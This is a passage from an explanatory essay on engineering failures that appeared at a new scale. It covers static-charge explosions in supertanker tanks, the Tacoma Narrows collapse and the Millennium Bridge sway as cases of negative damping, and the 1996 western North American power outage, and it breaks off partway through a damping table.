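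Hughes and his colleagues reproduced the electrical conditions of a ship's tank in an enclosure of 12 cubic metres. They had to match the ship's 40 kilovolts because the gas takes as much energy to ignite in a small tank as in a large one. At the ship's charge density, the enclosure would have reached only 0.4 kilovolts. The formula gives a required density of 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ coulombs per cubic metre for 40 kilovolts, about a hundred times the density on the ship, and Hughes used about 10⁻⁶. Slugs released into this mist ignited propane as they approached an earthed probe.

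Hughes judged that the higher charge density did not invalidate the experiment, and his formula for the main charging effect supports this because it contains the field but not the charge density. He also reports that the field in the enclosure exactly matched the ship's, which is harder to explain. The field at the wall of an empty sphere with potential V and radius R is 2V/R, so at equal potential it is nearly 13 times stronger in the smaller sphere. The match presumably depended on the fittings and on where the instruments were.

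A test in a small tank at the natural charge density would have been misleading. The spark's energy depends on the potential and on the slug's charge, which follows the field. For a given slug, the energy grows roughly as ρ²R³, so at a fixed charge density it is proportional to the tank's volume. The same slug would give a spark about 2,000 times weaker in the 12-cubic-metre tank than in the large one. The experimenters could build a useful small test by matching it to the large system, as engineers do with model ships, only because they already had measurements from large tanks.

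However, the formula assumes that charge density is independent of tank size. Barreto reports that with portable washing machines, the density is generally lower in larger tanks. He attributes this to coronas, which start when the field at a fitting reaches a certain strength and then remove charge as fast as washing adds it. If the coronas hold the field at the same limit in every tank, ρ falls as 1/R, and the potential grows in proportion to R rather than R². A 24,000-cubic-metre tank would then have about 13 times the potential of a 12-cubic-metre one, instead of about 160 times.

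This weakens the case that size alone caused the explosions. The relevant comparison is with earlier tankers rather than a laboratory enclosure. Doubling a tank's volume without changing its shape raises the potential by 59 per cent under the simple formula, and by only 26 per cent under the version with coronas. Larger washing machines may have mattered as much as larger tanks. Barreto noted that more powerful washing equipment raises both the field and the charge density in a given tank. Safety at Sea International's *The International Chamber of Shipping's Third Interim Report on Explosions* (1973) lists large washing machines among the possible contributors, along with recirculated or chemically treated water.

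### What the experiments left open

The experiments proved that a slug can ignite gas in a charged mist, but not that one did so on Marpessa, Mactra or Kong Haakon VII. Hughes considered the sequence plausible because crews had often reported isolated slugs in tanks, but he did not guarantee that it happens in normal washing. Barreto wrote that nobody had found a definite explanation for the three explosions. Objects that had fallen through charged mist in a large test tank carried inconsistent charges, close to the dangerous level. Barreto also listed other possible sources of a spark, such as a metal object that collects charge while resting on a layer of wax.

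Any explanation also has to account for how rarely washing caused an explosion. Barreto pointed out that tanks very often contained a flammable mixture during washing and that coronas were always present, yet most tankers were unharmed. Ignition therefore probably required an unusual coincidence, such as a large slug passing close to a fitting in a part of the tank where the mixture could burn. A few washes without an explosion would have been weak evidence that a new ship was safe.

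Tank explosions also happened on smaller ships. The tanker V.A. Fogg blew up in February 1972, on a voyage to clean benzene residue from her tanks, and all 39 people aboard died. At least 21 of her 27 cargo tanks contained explosive vapour. According to the NTSB's *Marine Casualty Report* (1974), the American investigators could not determine what had ignited the vapour, and charged mist was one of several possible causes. In its third report, the International Chamber of Shipping recommended that its guidelines on the atmosphere in tanks during washing apply to crude carriers of every size.

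### Removing the oxygen

Barreto proposed four approaches: chemicals in the washing water, a second mist of opposite charge, grids or wires to divide a tank into electrically smaller spaces, and inert gas. The first three reduce the charge or the voltage, so their success depends on having the right theory of the spark. Inert gas prevents the vapour from burning, whatever the source of ignition.

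Oil vapour burns in air only at concentrations between about 1 and 10 per cent. *Revised Guidelines For Inert Gas System* (1983), from the United Nations shipping agency, IMO, explains that adding a gas with little oxygen narrows this range from both ends. When oxygen falls from the normal 21 per cent to about 11, no mixture can burn. The guidelines allow at most 8 per cent, to leave a margin. A ship can use the exhaust from its own boilers, which contains about 5 per cent oxygen if the boilers burn well. Sea water sprayed inside a tower cools the gas and removes most of the soot and sulphur dioxide, and fans then blow the gas into the tanks.

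The protection lasts only as long as the crew keep oxygen out. If they open an inerted tank that is still rich in oil vapour, the incoming air can bring the mixture into the flammable range. They must first blow in more inert gas until too little vapour remains to burn, however much air is added.

Some tankers had used inert gas systems long before 1969. *The Development and Operation of an Inert Gas System for Oil Tankers*, a 1972 paper from the oil company BP, traces the method to an American company that tried it in 1925 and later gave it up. Sun Oil adopted it for all its seagoing tankers in 1932, after a serious explosion. BP fitted prototypes to two ships in 1961, partly hoping to reduce corrosion, and from 1963 put the system on every new crude carrier it built. It also offered royalty-free licences to equipment makers.

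International rules followed slowly. The IMO circular *Clarification of Inert Gas System Requirements Under SOLAS 1974, as Amended* (1988) describes a 1978 agreement that required inert gas on new tankers of 20,000 tonnes deadweight and above. Some existing ships of less than 40,000 tonnes could do without it if none of their tank-washing machines used more than 60 cubic metres of water an hour. From 2016 the requirement covered new tankers of 8,000 tonnes and above, according to MarineLink's *OCIMF Encourages Adoption of Inert Gas Systems* (2017). Explosions have continued despite these rules, according to Crossley's *Why do tankers keep exploding?* (2021), an article from a marine insurer.

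### A hull in one piece

Ships had already shown a different effect of size during the Second World War, when American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels with welded hulls. A riveted hull consists of separate plates, so a crack usually stops at the edge of a plate. Welding joins the plates into one continuous piece of steel, so a crack that started at the square corner of a hatch could run across the whole hull, and several ships broke in two. The engineer A. A. Griffith, working with glass, had explained in 1921 why a crack can suddenly run. As it lengthens, it releases elastic energy from the material around it and uses energy to create new surfaces, and beyond a critical length it releases more than it uses. The wartime steel resisted cracking when warm but became brittle in the cold. Engineers could already measure brittleness by striking a notched bar with a hammer,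 so this surprise was largely "untested", although few shipbuilders saw why such a test mattered for a welded hull.

### What kind of surprise

The high voltage in the tankers was a case of "unapplied" knowledge. Physicists had studied the charge on splashed and sprayed water for decades, mainly to understand thunderstorms, and the formula for a charged sphere follows from nineteenth-century physics. Hughes thought that, with hindsight, the role of static electricity looked almost obvious. The voltage was also "untested", because shipowners could have measured the field in their first large tanks during a wash. Barreto's bibliography includes a shipboard study of charging dated 8 May 1970, less than five months after the explosions, which suggests that suitable instruments were available.

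The slug spark is closer to "unknown". A shipowner who measured 40 kilovolts in 1968 would have had good reason to worry, but no tested explanation of how that voltage could produce a spark strong enough to ignite oil vapour. Even in 1979, Hughes told the marine engineers that nobody could, in general, predict the electrostatic behaviour of a particular system.

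## Two bridges: Tacoma Narrows, 1940, and the London Millennium Bridge, 2000

The wind twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, until most of its main span fell into the water on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. In June 2000 the Millennium Bridge in London swayed so far under its first crowds that people held on to the railings, and it closed after two days. Both bridges were filmed, and engineers have a good account of how the wind or an ordinary crowd fed energy into the deck. In each case, damping (the loss of energy that makes a vibration die away) decreased gradually, and violent motion began once it fell below zero.

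### Longer, narrower and lighter

A suspension bridge carries its roadway on cables slung between two towers. A roadway held only by cables would ripple under a heavy lorry, so builders stiffen it along both edges with trusses (frames of steel bars) or solid girders. Deeper trusses or girders make the roadway stiffer but use more steel.

Griggs (2022), an engineer who restores historic bridges, names the Williamsburg Bridge in New York as the last major one built by the older "elastic" method. That method treats the cable as if it kept its shape under load, so the truss has to do most of the stiffening. The newer deflection theory includes the cable's change of shape, which the tension in the cable resists. Suppose that traffic bends the deck into a single arc of length L. A girder of bending stiffness EI resists in proportion to EI(π/L)⁴, and a cable with tension H in proportion to H(π/L)².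 Dividing the cable's resistance by the girder's gives

HL²/(π²EI).

If the arc is twice as long, the cable contributes four times as much stiffness relative to the girder. In practice the increase is larger, because a longer bridge also has higher cable tension. On a long, heavy bridge, the girder therefore adds little stiffness under traffic, and a designer can save money by making it shallow.

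Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, first designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, a consulting engineer who had worked on the Golden Gate Bridge, proposed girders only 8 feet deep and lengthened the main span by 200 feet. According to American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down*, the state's chief engineer objected, but the federal agency paying for most of the bridge sided with Moisseiff. For many years, engineers had limited a bridge's span to 150 times its depth.

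| Bridge | Main span (ft) | Depth of stiffening (ft) | Span ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| Tacoma Narrows, Eldridge's design | 2,600 | 25 | 104 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 350 |
| Tacoma Narrows, replacement, 1950 | 2,800 | 33 | 85 |

The George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,500 feet, had a ratio of span to depth similar to Tacoma's. But as the forensic engineer Sean Brady points out, its deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, and Tacoma's less than 6,000. Tacoma's span was also 72 times its width of about 39 feet, more than twice the George Washington's ratio. As with model ships, matching one ratio was not enough, so the older bridge was a poor model for the new one.

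The theory behind these designs covered static forces, which stay constant or change slowly, such as the weight of the deck and traffic and the sideways pressure of a steady wind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was strong enough to withstand all of them, but the theory did not include forces that depend on how the deck is moving.

### The morning of the collapse

The deck rose and fell in waves even during construction, and people called the bridge Galloping Gertie. No one could later find any structural damage from this motion. Engineers had tried several remedies, including tying the deck to the cables at mid-span, and were studying others when the bridge fell.

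Griggs (2022) describes the last morning in a second article. The wind was at 38 miles per hour, and F. B. Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, was filming waves in the roadway that were about three feet high from crest to trough and passed at 38 cycles a minute. By 10 am, the wind had reached 42 miles per hour. The motion then slowed to 12 cycles a minute and changed to a twist, with one half of the main span tilting left while the other tilted right. The roadway tilted as far as 45 degrees each way. Three people crawled to safety from two cars, and shortly after 11 am most of the main span fell.

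The federal government asked three engineers to investigate: Othmar Ammann, designer of the George Washington Bridge; Theodore von Kármán, an aerodynamicist; and Glenn Woodruff. They published *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) less than five months after the collapse. They concluded that the bridge could safely resist the usual static forces, that it was extraordinarily flexible, and that rules for stiffness under static forces need not apply to dynamic ones (reprinted in Griggs). They thought that a clamp holding the mid-span ties to the north cable had slipped, and that this had probably started the twisting.

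### Negative damping instead of resonance

Many physics textbooks present the Tacoma Narrows collapse as an example of resonance. Resonance happens when an outside force pushes repeatedly at a structure's natural frequency, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing at the right moment each time. The timing of the force does not depend on whether the structure moves.

Vortices are one possible source of rhythm in a wind. They are whirls that a blunt object sheds alternately from its two sides as air flows past it. For many blunt shapes, their frequency is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 times the wind speed divided by the object's depth. An 8-foot girder in a 42-mile-per-hour wind (about 62 feet per second) would shed between 0.8 and 1.5 vortices per second. Each twist of the bridge took five seconds, so the pushes from the vortices came at least four times too fast to match the twisting.

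In a 1991 paper about undergraduate physics textbooks, Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan objected to the resonance explanation. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) describes the motion as self-excited, meaning that the twisting produced the forces that sustained it. Engineers call this flutter. Tacoma's deck had an H-shaped cross-section, with the roadway as the crossbar and a solid girder at each side. A vortex readily forms at the windward edge of such a shape, and the deck also twisted easily.

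A simple equation, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use with a reference to Billah and Scanlan, shows how motion of this kind grows. Let θ be the angle of twist, with θ′ its rate of change and θ″ its acceleration. Then

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0.

Here ω sets the natural frequency, b is the damping of the bridge itself, and a is the part of the wind's twisting force that acts in the direction of the motion. Its size depends on the wind speed v. The solution is an oscillation whose size changes as e^(kt), where t is time and

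k = (a − b)/2.

In a light wind, damping removed energy from the Tacoma Narrows deck faster than the wind added it, so any twist died away. Above a critical wind speed, the wind added energy faster than damping could remove it. The total damping was then negative, and the twisting gained energy with each swing.

In an invented example, a and b differ by 0.01 per second. A small twist then halves about every 139 seconds if b is larger, or doubles in the same time if a is larger. At that doubling rate, a twist of a tenth of a degree grows to 45 degrees in about 20 minutes. The force follows the bridge's frequency, so it doesn't need one of its own.

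Resonant motion should peak at one wind speed and weaken above it, while flutter should get worse as the wind rises. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* cites a 2003 article by Bernard Feldman, who found no resonance in how the twisting varied with wind speed. Ammann and colleagues had already concluded that twisting, once started in a strong wind, tended to grow. Their report includes wind-tunnel tests by a Professor Dunn at the California Institute of Technology, who measured changes in the damping of a twisting model of the deck.

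Scanlan suspected that too few people had read this report. Its overall message was also less clear than the test results. The *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* from Washington State's transport department summarises the report's stated cause as the random action of turbulent wind. The investigators found no convincing evidence that instability had caused the bridge's earlier up-and-down waves.

Explaining how the air supplied the energy took much longer. *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* credits a 2000 study by Larsen with the step missing from earlier work. Larsen tracked vortices that formed at the deck's windward edge and drifted across it. Whether they added energy depended on the timing of their drift relative to the deck's twisting, which gave a critical wind speed. Engineers still argue about what set off the twisting that morning,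 but Griggs notes that all the theories involve the deck being long, shallow, narrow and light.

### What engineers knew before 1940

Wind had been destroying suspension bridges since 1818. John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, reviewed these failures before building his own bridges, and regarded wind as the greatest danger. He stiffened his decks with trusses and added diagonal cables called stays, which check motion as it starts. According to the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, whose 1977 study Brady summarises, these measures worked so well that by the 1900s designers had probably stopped thinking about wind-driven failure. Later designers thought the stays were redundant and left them out.

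Ammann and colleagues admitted that engineers knew what wind had done to lighter and shorter bridges but had not realised that it could affect one as large as Tacoma. A large bridge is usually safer in wind because its deck is heavy, but Tacoma's designers had removed most of that weight.

Engineers had warnings from more recent bridges too. The Golden Gate Bridge undulated slightly in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge, between New York State and Ontario, had oscillations that Sibly and Walker called potentially destructive. Engineers added cables to several bridges of the 1930s, but Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that they could not agree on where the cables should go, because nobody fully understood the motion.

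Aircraft engineers understood flutter better. By the mid-1930s they could calculate it for thin wings, and in 1932 the engineer J. P. Den Hartog published a criterion for when wind makes an ice-coated power line gallop. A bridge designer could have learned from either that a steady wind can drive an oscillation. But the wing theory would have been inaccurate for Tacoma, because air flows smoothly over a thin wing but separates from a blunt deck. The engineer Friedrich Bleich applied it to the bridge after the collapse, which Scanlan considered a clear mistake.

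Wind tunnel tests were a more practical way to find out. In the 1950s Farquharson and a colleague tested short sections of model deck for several bridges, including the original Tacoma Narrows and the Golden Gate. The models of those two decks were strongly unstable in twist. In 1971 Scanlan and his student John Tomko published a method for using such a model to measure how the air forces respond to the deck's motion. Engineers use the measured coefficients, called flutter derivatives, to calculate the wind speed at which flutter starts on the full bridge.

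Even this method involves extrapolation, because a small model in a slow wind tunnel has a Reynolds number several orders of magnitude too low. Engineers usually argue that this matters little because a deck's sharp edges fix the points where the air separates from it, but Scanlan called that assumption mostly unverified. Still, as of 2002 he knew of no comparable collapse since 1940. The Golden Gate Bridge has evidently shared some of Tacoma's weakness for decades without failing. Scanlan rated its stability as only marginally acceptable even after engineers stiffened it in about 1955.

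### A crowd that removes damping

The Millennium Bridge is a 333-metre footbridge, in three spans, between St Paul's Cathedral and the Tate Modern gallery. Its cables rise only 2.3 metres over the 144-metre central span, so it looks thin from the side. On 10 June 2000, up to 2,000 people were on it at once. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article in Ingenia by two engineers from Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, reports that it moved up and down as predicted but sideways far more than predicted. The swaying died down whenever the crowd thinned or stopped walking.

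People push slightly sideways with each step, alternating left and right, so a full cycle takes two steps, or about a second at a normal pace. The Millennium Bridge had natural sideways frequencies of 0.49, 0.77 and 1.05 hertz (cycles per second) on its central, south and north spans. Designers had neglected the sideways pushes because they are about a tenth as strong as the vertical ones and should largely cancel out in a crowd.

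Arup arranged laboratory tests with people on moving platforms, and from July 2000 had volunteers walk on the bridge itself. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) reports the main result, that the average walker pushes with a force F = kV, where V is the sideways speed of the deck and k is a constant. The push acts in the direction the deck is already moving. An ordinary damper's force is also proportional to speed but acts in the opposite direction, so each walker cancels a little of the bridge's damping.

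The critical size of crowd follows from this result. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, use these quantities:

- N, the number of people walking on the span;
- M, the modal mass, which is the mass that effectively takes part in the sway, in kilograms;
- f, the natural frequency of the sway, in hertz;
- c, the damping ratio, which is the bridge's own damping as a fraction of the amount that would stop a displaced deck from swinging past its centre;
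- k, the walking-force constant, about 300 newtons for each metre per second of deck speed.

The bridge's own damping force is 4πcfMx′, where x is the displacement at the point that sways most and x′ is that point's speed.

1. At a place where the deck moves φ times as far as at the maximum, it also moves φ times as fast, so a walker there pushes with a force kφx′.
2. A push at that place is only φ times as effective in driving the sway, so the walker contributes kφ²x′.
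3. If people are evenly spread and the deck sways in the shape of half a sine wave, φ² averages one half. The whole crowd contributes Nkx′/2.
4. The net damping is therefore 4πcfM − Nk/2, which reaches zero when

N = 8πcfM/k.

*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) uses a mass of 113,000 kilograms and a frequency of about 1.03 hertz for the north span. With k = 300, each 1 per cent of damping then allows about 98 walkers. Published damping values vary considerably. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reported about 1 per cent for the bridge, which gives a critical crowd of 98. Other researchers have used 0.75 per cent for the north span, which gives 73, and the value in Belykh and colleagues' simulations works out at 2 per cent, which gives 195.

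In Arup's test on the north span, large swaying began at about 160 people. A damping ratio of 1.7 per cent gives a threshold of 166 people, within the published range, but choosing that ratio after the test makes the result a fit rather than a prediction. Low and Burnton warn that designers rarely know a bridge's natural damping with any confidence, so a forecast made from drawings could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

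### A straight line and a sudden sway

Dividing the net damping by 4πfM gives a net damping ratio of c(1 − N/N₀), where N₀ is the critical number of walkers. Net damping therefore falls linearly as the number of walkers, N, increases, and *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* reaches the same result. The table uses c = 1.7 per cent and N₀ = 166 to calculate what happens to a small sway on the north span.

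| Walkers | Net damping ratio | A small sway then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70% | halves in 6 seconds |
| 83 | 0.85% | halves in 13 seconds |
| 150 | 0.16% | halves in 65 seconds |
| 166 | 0 | neither grows nor fades |
| 200 | −0.35% | doubles in 31 seconds |
| 250 | −0.86% | doubles in 12 seconds |

Each additional walker removes the same amount of damping, even at the critical number of 166. But someone who measures only the bridge's sway would see very little with 83 or 150 walkers and violent movement with 200. As the Arup engineers wrote in Ingenia, a bridge's good behaviour below the critical number does not indicate how it will behave above it.

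Someone who measured damping instead could predict the threshold. They could push the deck sideways with no walkers, with 40 and with 80, time how quickly the sway fades in each case, plot the damping against the number of walkers, and extend the line to zero damping. This forecast depends on knowing which quantity falls steadily, a problem that also arises with the test scores of language models.

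The threshold does not depend on how far the deck is moving. Low and Burnton explain that doubling the sway quadruples both the energy that walkers put in and the energy that damping removes, so the balance stays the same. They also note that with more than the critical number of people on the deck, the swaying did not always start at once, as if people walked at random until something, perhaps a gust, moved the deck enough. A crowd test could therefore fail to show that a bridge was unstable.

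The combination of a light deck and an unusually large crowd, about 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre at the peak, was a more important change than the bridge's length, whose role is less obvious. A deck twice as long has about twice the mass and room for twice as many people, so at the same frequency the critical number of people per square metre hardly changes. Length matters mainly because a longer span tends to sway more slowly, and Arup found the effect only below about 1.3 hertz. Short walkways on slender columns can sway just as slowly.

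### Did the walkers fall into step?

The Arup engineers thought that people matched their steps to a chance movement of the deck because this was more comfortable, and that their pushes then added up. In 2005 the mathematician Steven Strogatz and colleagues modeled this idea by treating each walker as an oscillator with a natural pace that the deck's movement could speed up or slow down. In the model, the walkers' steps stay random and the bridge stays still below a critical crowd size. Above that size, some walkers fall into step with the sway and increase it, which brings more walkers into step.

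The model reproduced the critical number of about 160, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Strogatz and colleagues used the critical number seen on the north span to estimate an unknown constant in the model. That constant sets how strongly the deck's motion shifts a walker's steps. They called their equation for walkers tentative and said that experiments on moving platforms could test it.

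Belykh and colleagues argue that the bridge became unstable first and that any matching of steps followed. If two people are mirror images of each other, one leaning left and the other right, their sideways pushes cancel. When the deck moves left while their feet are down, the angle of one person's leg increases and the other's decreases. The pushes then no longer cancel, and the net force is in the direction of the deck's motion. Averaged over a crowd, this effect produces negative damping even if nobody changes the timing of their steps.

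Researchers simulated three kinds of walker, adding people to a model of the Millennium Bridge one at a time. The simplest walkers could not synchronise, but the bridge still became unstable. The other two kinds could fall into step, but did so only after the sway had begun. In every case, large motion started roughly when the calculated net damping reached zero.

Observations from real bridges mostly support the view that a crowd can make a bridge sway without walking in step. The famous film of the Millennium Bridge's opening day shows heads and shoulders moving together, as they would on any swaying deck, but Belykh and colleagues know of no footage that shows feet landing together. On the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, video analysis suggested that at most 20 per cent of the crowd were in step. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways motions at once, and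 neither matched the average walking pace. The physicist Brian Josephson had made a similar argument four days after the Millennium Bridge opened, when he compared its walkers to people trying to keep their balance in a small boat.

The cause isn't settled, because evidence about how people place their feet on a moving surface is limited, and at some combinations of pace and bridge frequency the simulated walkers added damping instead of removing it. The answer affects the design of other bridges. If matching steps were the cause, designers could prevent the problem by keeping a bridge's frequency away from that of normal walking. Belykh and colleagues consider this approach potentially dangerous, because negative damping can occur at any frequency in the range they studied. For the Millennium Bridge, Arup could calculate the critical crowd size from measured values of k without knowing the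 cause.

### Earlier swaying bridges and the repair

Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges that walkers have made sway sideways, many of them before 2000, when Bridge Design & Engineering described the effect as previously unrecognised. A German footbridge moved strongly in 1972 under 300 to 400 people. Demonstrators set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying in 1975, and a crowd did the same to the Golden Gate Bridge at its fiftieth anniversary in 1987. Researchers published measurements from the Toda Park Bridge in 1993. Arup found some of these reports only after its own bridge had moved, and none gave a value for the force that a designer could have used.

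A similar problem had appeared only a year earlier on the Passerelle Solférino, a footbridge in Paris. According to Petroski, 150 people danced on it before it opened in 1999, to a beat chosen to reveal any tendency to vibrate. The bridge passed the test but swayed on its first day. Dancing to a fixed beat tests for resonance with an outside rhythm, and may reveal nothing about how walkers respond to a moving deck.

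Arup considered making the Millennium Bridge stiffer. This would have meant roughly tripling its lowest frequency, from 0.49 hertz to above 1.3. Because frequency rises only with the square root of stiffness, the bridge would have needed at least nine times the stiffness and a great deal of extra structure. The engineers instead fitted 37 viscous dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers, and designed them for two people per square metre over the whole deck. The central span needed a damping ratio of more than 20 per cent. The bridge reopened in February 2002, and the swaying has not come back.

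Engineers soon used the new knowledge elsewhere. *Long span steel pedestrian bridge at Singapore Changi Airport* describes a 140-metre footbridge for which calculations predicted excessive vibration. In a test with 150 people, the bridge's sideways motion grew steadily, much as the Millennium Bridge's had, but stayed far smaller.

### A failure every thirty years?

Sibly and Walker examined 143 structural accidents and noticed that major failures of metal bridges had occurred about 30 years apart: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and several box-girder bridges around 1970. They argued that after a design succeeds, engineers extend it to longer or more slender bridges, where an effect that was once minor becomes the main one. They blamed the failures on "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Thirty years is also roughly a professional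 generation, long enough for engineers to forget why a method had limits.

That explanation fits Tacoma very well, but the regular timing is weak evidence. Five dates give only four intervals, and Sibly and Walker picked the failures from a much longer list because they seemed to belong together. They offered the timing as a point for discussion rather than a serious observation. The Tay Bridge fits the group poorly, since Petroski notes that none of its individual spans went beyond the experience of the day, and the president of the court of inquiry condemned its construction and maintenance as well as its design. The explanation's conditions are also broad. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) lists longer spans, more slender decks, growing confidence in analysis or smaller safety margins, and at least one of these applies to most periods of bridge building.

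In the early 1990s Petroski used the pattern to suggest that a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from its towers on straight cables, might fail dramatically around 2000. Such bridges were getting longer and their cables often vibrated, but by 2004 no completed one had collapsed. He then proposed that the Solférino and Millennium footbridges fulfilled the prediction. They do fit the pattern in that a minor effect became important, but they were a different type of bridge and neither fell down. A forecast that allows such substitutions is very hard to prove wrong. Sibly and Walker's work is more useful as a reason to look for neglected effects when engineers push a design further than as a way to predict when a failure will happen.

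### What kind of surprise

Tacoma Narrows was a case of "unapplied" knowledge, because its designers could have learned from more than a century of wind failures, Roebling's remedies, and recent bridges that moved. It was also "untested", since the measurements Dunn made on a small model within months of the collapse could have been made in 1938. Ammann disagreed with this kind of judgement. He wrote that for structures of a new magnitude "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide", and that engineers must accept some failures in order to make progress. He was right that nobody could have calculated the critical wind speed from theory, which became possible only 30 years later. But seeing the model twist violently would have given a designer enough reason to reject an 8-foot girder.

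The Millennium Bridge was mainly an "untested" case. It was also partly "unapplied", because reports of other swaying bridges should have alerted its designers, but they could not have calculated from those reports how many people would start the swaying. Tests with a few volunteers on a moving platform could have supplied the missing constant, k, before construction began, and Arup found it within months once it started looking.

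## A power grid: the Western North American outage of August 1996

On 10 August 1996, power began to surge back and forth along the lines between Canada, the Pacific Northwest and California. The surges grew for a little over a minute, and then the western grid broke into four islands and 7.49 million customers lost power. As on the two bridges, damping had fallen below zero. But the grid's engineers already knew this motion well and had a computer model of it. *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) replayed the day's events in the standard model, and the simulated grid stayed stable.

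### How joined grids swing

A generator produces alternating current by turning a rotor, and all the rotors on a grid turn in step, producing 60 cycles a second in North America. A power line between two regions acts like a spring. If the northern rotors get slightly ahead, more power flows south, which slows the northern rotors and speeds up the southern ones. The rotors are heavy, so they overshoot, and the flow swings back and forth in what engineers call an inter-area oscillation. *Modes of Inter-Area Oscillations* (2013), from WECC, the council that coordinates the western grid, describes generators in Canada and the Pacific Northwest swinging against those in the desert Southwest and Southern California.

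These swings appeared as soon as engineers joined the two regions. *Damping for the Northwest* (Schleif and White, 1966) reports that oscillations tripped the first link out of service and threatened to limit its usefulness. Schleif and White reproduced the swings in an analog study, using a much smaller system that obeys the same equations as the grid. The study pointed to sources of negative damping that might be impractical to correct directly, so they proposed offsetting them with special control of fast-responding generators. Controlling one large steam unit would be enough, which they called a "startlingly small" effort for such large systems.

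The frequency of a swing follows from a short calculation. Let δ be the angle by which one region's rotors lead the other's. The power through the tie is P sin δ, where P is the most the tie can carry. If the angle increases slightly from its working value δ₀, the flow rises by K times the increase, where K = P cos δ₀ is the stiffness of the tie. The extra flow pulls the leading rotors back:

(2H/ω₀)δ″ = −K(δ − δ₀).

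Here δ″ is the acceleration of the angle and ω₀ is the grid's normal frequency, 377 radians per second. H is the effective inertia, the energy stored in the rotors divided by a reference power, which gives a value in seconds. The solution is a swing at

ω = √(Kω₀/(2H)).

If one machine with H = 4 seconds swings against a very large grid through a tie with K = 1, ω is 6.9 radians per second, or about 1.1 hertz. If a weaker tie with K = 0.5 instead joins two regions of fifteen such machines each, the swing is slower. Each region has an inertia of 60 seconds, and two equal masses swinging against each other have an effective inertia of half that of one mass, which here is 30 seconds. The frequency is therefore about 0.28 hertz, or one swing every three and a half seconds.

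Neither region could show this slow swing alone. *Thirty Years after 1996* (Trudnowski, 2026), a review of the western grid's oscillations, gives a real example. In one of the grid's modes (patterns of swinging, each with its own frequency), Alberta moves against the rest of the grid at 0.20 to 0.30 hertz. The mode disappears when Alberta disconnects. Although the swing exists only in the joined system, its frequency follows from the properties of the parts.

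### How a voltage regulator can feed a swing

Damping is harder to calculate than frequency because it depends on control equipment. A generator's rotor is an electromagnet, and a device called an exciter supplies its current. A regulator adjusts that current to keep the voltage steady. According to Trudnowski, utilities replaced slow exciters with fast electronic ones around the 1980s. The fast exciters help generators stay in step after a sudden fault, but they had the unintended effect of reducing the damping of oscillations.

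On a heavily loaded long line, a generator's voltage tends to drop as its rotor swings ahead. The regulator responds by strengthening the magnet, which brakes the rotor. But the magnet's coil delays the change, so the extra braking peaks after the rotor has started to swing back, when it is already running slow. If the angle varies as sin ωt, the rotor's extra speed varies as cos ωt, and braking of size A with a delay φ is

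A sin(ωt − φ) = A cos φ sin ωt − A sin φ cos ωt.

The first term acts like a stiffer spring. The second reduces braking when the rotor runs fast and increases it when the rotor runs slow, the opposite of what a damper does. When this term outweighs all other damping, the swing grows.

A power system stabilizer corrects the timing. It typically measures the rotor's speed and sends the regulator another signal early enough to compensate for the coil's delay, so the extra braking arrives while the rotor is running fast. But stabilizers can only change the voltage signal by less than a tenth of its normal value. Once a stabilizer or exciter reaches its limit, it stops adding damping, and Trudnowski notes that this often happens when the grid needs damping most.

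### The afternoon of 10 August

Large amounts of power were flowing south from Canada and the upper Columbia River that Saturday. Generators on the lower Columbia, which normally support the voltage along the route, were producing little, partly because of programmes to protect migrating fish. Two major lines were already out of service, and maintenance on a transformer had weakened voltage control near Portland.

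At 3:42 pm, the Keeler–Allston line, carrying 1,300 megawatts, sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to other lines, loading some to as much as 115 per cent of their rating, and voltages fell. Five minutes later, a faulty relay disconnected one of these lines and another sagged into a tree. At about the same time, the protection on the exciters at McNary Dam malfunctioned and disconnected thirteen generators one after another.

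The oscillations began at once. Automatic controls raised output to replace McNary's power, mostly on the upper Columbia, which put more load on the weakened lines to the south. A direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles then began to swing, and the oscillations grew faster. At 3:48:52 the main alternating-current lines between Oregon and California tripped. Kosterev and colleagues put the total loss at 30,390 megawatts. A scheme to split the grid in a controlled way was out of service, and unnecessary generator trips in the south made the damage worse.

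John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory added measurements of the north–south swing in a comment printed with the paper. The last column of the table is calculated from his damping figures.

| Time | Event | Frequency (Hz) | Damping | Size of each swing relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:52 am | Insertion of a braking resistor | 0.285 | 8.4% | 59% |
| 2:52 pm | Loss of the John Day–Marion line | 0.264 | 3.7% | 79% |
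| 3:42 pm | Loss of the Keeler–Allston line | 0.264 | 3.5% | 80% |
| 3:47 pm | Start of the growing oscillation | 0.238 | −3.1% | 122% |
| 3:48 pm | Just before separation | 0.216 | −6.3% | 149% |

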